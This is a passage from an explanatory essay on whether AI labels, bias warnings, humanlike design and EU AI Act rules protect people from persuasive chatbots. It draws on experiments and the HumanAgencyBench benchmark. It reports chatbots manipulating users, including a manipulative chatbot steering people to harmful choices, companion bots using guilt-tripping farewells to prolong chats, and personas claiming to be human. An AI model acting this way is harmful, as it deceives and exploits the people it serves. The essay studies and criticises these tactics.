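People noticed the labels, since 92% of those who saw one believed it. But the word "expert" may have offset some distrust of AI, and a short text gives readers little reason to imagine an agent behind it. The data are also from 2024. Older participants responded less well to the AI label than to the human one, though age was the only one of five background characteristics that made a difference.

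Describing a chatbot as an AI rather than an "expert" did not significantly change how much it persuaded people in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025). The study included 955 people who believed a conspiracy theory or something else that experts reject. GPT-4o argued against the belief over two rounds of chat, in either a neutral or a humanlike style. People's confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for other beliefs, and the style made no significant difference either.

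The comparison was weaker than it sounds, because an "expert" isn't necessarily a human. Afterwards, only 45% of the people who had supposedly talked to an expert clearly described a human, and 21% suspected an AI. But leaving out those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a similar method for conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and found a large difference. Some participants knew they were debating with an AI, while others believed they were debating with a human, such as a journalist. Compared with a control group, confidence in the theory fell by 7.88 points with the AI label and 13.76 points with the human one. Being honest about the machine therefore cost

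(13.76 − 7.88) / 13.76 ≈ 43%

of its effect. People found the supposed AI less neutral and more of a threat to their freedom to think what they liked. Among those who knew it was an AI, the amount of agency they saw in it had no detectable relationship with how far they changed their minds (a correlation of 0.02).

Part of the 43% may arise because the researchers excluded 87 people who were told their partner was human but doubted it. This could have left a more trusting group, though the excluded people had held similar beliefs beforehand. Ballot and colleagues suggest that the source matters more for health because the subject is personal, and that people have become warier of chatbots since the earlier study. If the second explanation is right, AI labels may be becoming more effective.

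The experiments also had different baselines. A label has more to correct when readers would otherwise believe a convincing lie about who wrote the text. If they would otherwise be told nothing, it corrects little, because many of them have no firm belief about the author. In the no-label group of Gallegos and colleagues, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure.

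Labels may also change people's opinions of a machine more than their behavior. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people rated an adviser as less competent after learning that it was an AI, but were just as willing to use or share its advice. *Feeling or thinking?*, a paper on AI customer service in online education, cites a study in which customers found a chatbot less knowledgeable and empathetic if they learned it was a chatbot before the conversation. Late disclosure reduced this effect, so a company that wants the benefits of seeming human has a reason to disclose late.

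The messages in these experiments were all designed to help people, or at least not to deceive them. Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in their messages by hand, and the debunking chatbots argued against unfounded beliefs. The experiments therefore can't show whether a label makes people more likely to reject bad advice than good advice. If it weakens the influence of both equally, it protects people from bad advice but also makes them learn less from good advice.

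### Why knowing it's a machine isn't enough

People can know that something is a machine and still respond to it as an agent. In the earlier inequality for pleas, p × h + s > c, a person weighs the chance that the other party can suffer (p), the harm refusing would do if it can (h) and their own discomfort at refusing (s) against what they would give up by saying yes (c).

Suppose that h is 20 and s is 1. Someone who thinks they are talking to a person sets p at 1, so they will agree to any sacrifice smaller than 21. If a label reduces p to 0.05, the limit falls to 2. The label prevents large sacrifices, but the person will still agree to another minute of conversation, which is a sacrifice of 1. Someone who always knew it was a machine already had p at 0.05, so the label doesn't change their limit. The students who heard Nao's plea and the people who said goodbye to the AI companion Jessie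 were in this position.

A more specific notice that the machine cannot feel anything could reduce p to zero, but the limit would still be 1 because s doesn't depend on belief.

An "AI" label doesn't show how accurate the machine is or whose interests it serves. The label gives someone who thinks AI is good at arithmetic no reason to doubt its sums. And if people assume that machines want nothing, the label may make them less careful.

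### Warnings about motives

A warning can directly address a chatbot's motives. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested such warnings on 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on an issue such as whether tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Participants then discussed the issue with ChatGPT for three rounds while it argued for the economists' view.

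Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28%. The milder warning reduced it by 23%. Among people who had firmly held the misconception, 34% completely reversed their view without a warning, and 22% did so after the strongest one.

The earlier formula for advice from a suspect source, (1 − q) × w, predicts a 28% reduction if a warning raises q, the suspected chance of a hidden purpose, from zero to 0.28. The warning apparently made people somewhat doubtful, but far from ready to ignore the machine.

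People who were warned also kept listening. Those who read the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, which is roughly what a safeguard against manipulation should encourage. But the chatbot they were resisting had instructions to be truthful, and the warning gave them no information about whether its claims were accurate. Someone could use the same warning to try to make people distrust a truthful chatbot.

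Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than a general message that AI models can be biased and that their developers try to correct this. That may help explain why the disclaimer about AI mistakes had so little effect in the experiments on writing assistants. A warning probably needs to give people a specific reason to think that this machine may be working against them on this subject.

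Teaching people how machines influence them might work better than a brief warning. The advice to treat the bot like a human in the prisoner's dilemma was teaching of this kind, and it failed, but it was only one sentence long, so its failure is weak evidence against fuller training.

### Deciding before hearing the machine

Another safeguard is to have people make up their own minds before they see any advice. In experiments by Logg and colleagues, people who had already made an estimate seemed to rely on the algorithm less than people who hadn't. If a machine's answer is deliberately 50 points too high, someone who started with the right answer and gives the machine's answer a weight of 0.4 ends up 20 points too high, rather than the 50 they would be off by if they adopted it. But the same habit also makes people underuse good advice.

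Deciding before talking to a machine isn't enough to protect people when it argues back. In the study by Sabour and colleagues, people rated all the options before they talked to a manipulative chatbot, and it still led many of them to harmful choices. Most persuasion experiments record people's opinions beforehand to measure the change, so their results show how much influence remains with this safeguard in place. But they had no comparison group that skipped this step, so they can't show how much the safeguard helped.

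### Removing the human-like parts

Making a machine less humanlike protects people only if it removes a feature that influences them. The humanlike style that Boissin and colleagues tested did not make the chatbot more persuasive, so removing it would not make the chatbot less persuasive. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied, slowing the AI down made it seem more human but less persuasive. Giving a chatbot a robotic manner would do little to protect users who are swayed by a long list of factual claims, whether or not the claims are true.

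Removing pleas is more promising. Almost everyone switched Nao off when it didn't beg, and people left Jessie sooner after a neutral goodbye. The wellness app Flourish produced no manipulative farewells, so a companion app can evidently run without them.

A rule against machines claiming feelings would not cover Jessie's most effective tactic, promising one more thing to say. A machine with no apparent emotions could use that tactic just as well.

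### HumanAgencyBench

Regulators and buyers could more easily demand such changes if they could measure how a chatbot behaves. *HUMANAGENCYBENCH* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI assistants support people's ability to shape their own future. It covers six kinds of behaviour, with 500 simulated user messages for each. One language model wrote the messages and another scored the replies. The table shows the average scores of 20 assistants, where 100% is best.

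| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Leaves out crucial information | 12.8% |
| Encourage learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | 30.5% |
| Correct misinformation | Includes one false claim in a long passage | 30.7% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Proposes a personal or professional relationship | 37.2% |
| Defer important decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision | 38.7% |
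| Avoid value manipulation | States an unusual value and asks for help with a choice | 41.6% |

The benchmark starts each reply at 10 points and deducts some for each fault. In one example, a statistics student asked for help understanding a problem without a direct explanation. An assistant explained it anyway and lost 7 points for giving a complete answer, 5 for leaving the student nothing to do, 4 for asking no guiding questions and 2 for offering no way to continue learning. This brought its score to −8, which the benchmark counts as 0.

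The test of social boundaries is the most relevant to apparent feelings. An assistant loses points if, for instance, it agrees to be the user's partner or claims that it can check in on them when it can't. One version of Claude scored 93.5%, so developers can largely prevent this behaviour. But newer models don't always do better. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 21.0%, down from 58.3% for Gemini 2 Flash.

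The test of value manipulation is narrower than its name suggests. Its simulated users care about things like palindromic numbers, and an assistant loses points for steering them towards a conventional benefit such as money. This tests whether the assistant respects odd preferences, but not whether it would secretly push someone towards a product. The test of relationships is also limited. The simulated user always proposes the relationship, so a chatbot could score well and still make people feel guilty about leaving.

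The benchmark also scores single replies, with no real person in the conversation and no hidden instructions from an operator. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the assistant best at asking clarifying questions did worse after almost any addition to the message, even a request to be helpful. A company's instructions could presumably change the scores just as easily. The researchers expect many effects on people's agency to be too subtle or gradual for such a test to detect. The assistants they tested are also now at least a year old.

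People also disagree about what good behaviour looks like. Individual raters' agreement with the average of the other raters was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The scoring model's agreement with the average human rating was 0.58. Some users would reject the assumption that an assistant supports their agency by refusing to be their companion.

### What European law requires

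Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that this covers chatbots, humanoid robots, AI companions and robotic pets. Providers don't have to tell people if it is obvious that they are dealing with an AI, but the guidelines limit this exception to cases where there is almost no doubt. A character in a single-player video game may qualify, but a robot pet that closely resembles a real animal doesn't.

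One prominent notice is usually enough, but the European Commission expects repeated reminders in riskier situations, such as when users may become emotionally attached, are children or elderly, or want financial or health advice. A system must also identify itself whenever someone asks what it is or seems confused. Under the Commission's interpretation of the law, a persona like "Big sis Billie" could not insist to a European user that it was real.

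These rules should be effective against machines that pass as human. They address apparent feelings and apparent competence only indirectly, by reminding people in risky situations that they are talking to an AI. A companion chatbot with a permanent AI label can still say it will be lonely, and a financial chatbot with one can still sound far more reliable than it is. According to the guidelines, disclosure should help people avoid relying too much on AI and adjust their trust, but the experiments on labels support this only modestly.

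The duty to tell people they are interacting with AI also doesn't cover text auto-completion, which the European Commission doesn't regard as direct interaction. It probably wouldn't cover the assistants that changed people's opinions by suggesting how to continue their sentences. Their users already knew they were using AI, so they would have learned nothing new from a label.

The guidelines' most useful requirement is that AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. This helps because an apparent agent hides the people behind it. A customer who knows that a bargaining machine represents the seller has a reason to be careful, even if the machine seems to want nothing. It's less clear what the requirement would mean for a companion chatbot, which appears to act for its user while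 earning money for its owner.

Article 5 goes further by banning subliminal techniques and "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This could cover machines that fake feelings or expertise. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate, so a company couldn't escape it just by showing that its chatbot's guilt trips emerged in training.

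The ban is narrow because it applies only where significant harm has occurred or is likely. Keeping someone in a chat for an extra 80 seconds clearly doesn't qualify. Doing so every night for a year might, particularly if the person loses sleep or friends, but it would be difficult to prove that the farewells caused this. The ban has applied since February 2025, but authorities must assess each case individually, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Companies and their users therefore can't easily tell in advance which tactics are illegal.

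Labelling a chatbot doesn't make its other behaviour legal. The European Commission states that a system can meet the duty to inform people and still break the ban on manipulation.

### The case for humanlike machines

Stricter rules could deprive people of humanlike designs that sometimes help them. Facelike features can help students learn, and a pleasant voice may persuade a lonely care-home resident to take a walk. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ask whether machines should sometimes even be allowed to pass as human. If people cooperate better when they don't know their partner is a bot, and earn more as a result, they might reasonably prefer not to know.

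People couldn't give permission case by case, since a machine that asks whether it may pose as a human reveals that it is a machine. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues therefore suggest that people would have to agree on a general policy. They compare this to orchestras holding auditions behind a screen so that the jury judges only the playing. But the jury knows the screen is there, and it hides only irrelevant information, whereas a bot that poses as a human gives people a false belief. The policy would also make it easier for dishonest operators to deceive people in this way.

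The benefits that defenders of humanlike design point to often don't require a false impression. The conversations run by Boissin and colleagues reduced unfounded beliefs just as well when people knew they were talking to an AI. Some benefits depend on the machine not seeming like a person. Ballot and colleagues cite research on mental health care and alcohol counselling in which people were willing to discuss stigmatised subjects with a chatbot because it didn't judge them.

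This reply doesn't work everywhere. In the COVID-19 experiment, the supposed humans were nearly twice as effective as the acknowledged AI, so a health service that discloses its use of AI may correct fewer false beliefs. The title of a 2024 paper by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, cited by Boissin and colleagues, reports that AI can help people feel heard but that an AI label reduces this effect. If feeling heard partly means believing that somebody is listening, a machine labeled as AI can't fully provide it.

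Designers can still make honest robots engaging and persuasive. A tutoring robot can hold a child's attention with an expressive face without claiming that wrong answers hurt it. The care-home robot could tell the resident that his daughter hopes he will go for a walk, if that is true. This also appeals to his sympathy, but for someone who can feel disappointed, and he can check with her.
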